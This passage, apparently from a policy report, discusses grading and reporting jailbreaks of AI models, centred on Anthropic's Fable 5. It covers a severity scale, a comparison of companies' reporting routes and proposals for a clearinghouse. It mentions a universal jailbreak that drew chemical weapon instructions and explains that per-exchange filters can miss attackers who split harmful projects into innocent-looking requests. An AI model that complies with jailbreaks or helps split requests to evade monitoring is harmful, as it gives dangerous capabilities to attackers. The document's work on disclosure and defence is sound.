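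On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would presumably rate CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. This is a reason to be cautious about the scale as well as the finding. Anthropic drafted the scale during a dispute in which its main argument was that other models could do the same, and the scale makes that argument decisive. The reasoning is sound for a single decision, since blocking one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But if every company applied it to a weakness that several models share, each could point to the others and rate its own jailbreak at zero.

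Resilient Cyber mainly criticises the scale for leaving out where a model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS base scores have a similar gap, and organisations misused them for years by fixing flaws in order of score without checking whether anyone was exploiting those flaws. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced rules based on CVSS with a decision procedure called SSVC. Resilient Cyber expects that jailbreak ratings will also need to account for how each organisation uses its models.

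The other concern is who does the rating. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility, and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Its author has a stake in this suggestion as a founding member of OWASP's rating project for AI flaws. Hayum would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from several companies. His proposed scale also covers whether a jailbreak keeps working through long conversations and agent tasks, which none of Anthropic's four criteria measures directly.

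### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Amazon could reach Anthropic's staff and the Treasury Secretary within days, which most people who find a jailbreak can't do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the reporting routes that companies offered in August 2026.

| Company and subject | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open programme | No confidentiality agreement and no payment; finders may publish after agreeing the timing |
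| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Reward programme | Anthropic must accept the researcher, who signs a confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, same four subjects | Reward programme | Much the same |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in its products | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An e-mail address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | None for jailbreaks | Its disclosure rules exclude them |

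Anthropic's open programme is the newest and least restrictive of these routes. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies, which matters because many techniques work on several models. Anthropic launched the programme after the ban. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe outside pressure made it more open than the company's older programme for weapons-related jailbreaks, where the danger is at least as great. Researchers in the older programme need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it.

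Barton-Cooper had tried the weaker routes himself. In October 2025 he e-mailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Companies may avoid answering for fear of lawsuits, because a written record that they knew of a danger could later help prove negligence. Companies that do accept reports grade the severity themselves, usually by unpublished rules, and look better if they grade it low.

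People who find ordinary software flaws usually give the maker a limited time to fix them before publishing. If a flaw affects several makers, a coordinating body such as CERT/CC, founded in 1988, can notify them all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would also grade reports and publish statistics on how quickly companies respond. In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but companies don't have to take part.

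Such a system might have slowed events in June, because a neutral body could have repeated Amazon's tests on other models before anyone demanded a shutdown, though it would not have bound the government. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to give them early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. An executive order of 2 June had already set out a voluntary system for companies to share models up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path.

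### What had changed by December 2026

Work on a common scale extended beyond Anthropic and its partners. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which makes a shared standard more likely, but the companies would still be grading their own products.

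Anthropic also extended its monitoring. Filters that check one exchange at a time can miss an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. Catching such patterns requires storing the conversations, but some business customers don't allow Anthropic to store theirs. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that entered public testing in November and looks for misuse across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

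Little public evidence of harm from Fable 5 had emerged by early autumn. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, whose outputs somebody used to train another model. This fits Anthropic's view that the safeguards work, but the report covers only misuse the company noticed, and Fable 5 had been continuously available for just two months.

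Anthropic has nevertheless become more cautious about releases. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June the government had stopped a release over one narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic had warned that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new models. Anthropic's own pause doesn't require the filters to be perfect, so the company will have to decide how much improvement is enough to end it. A high block rate against techniques it already knows isn't enough to decide this.
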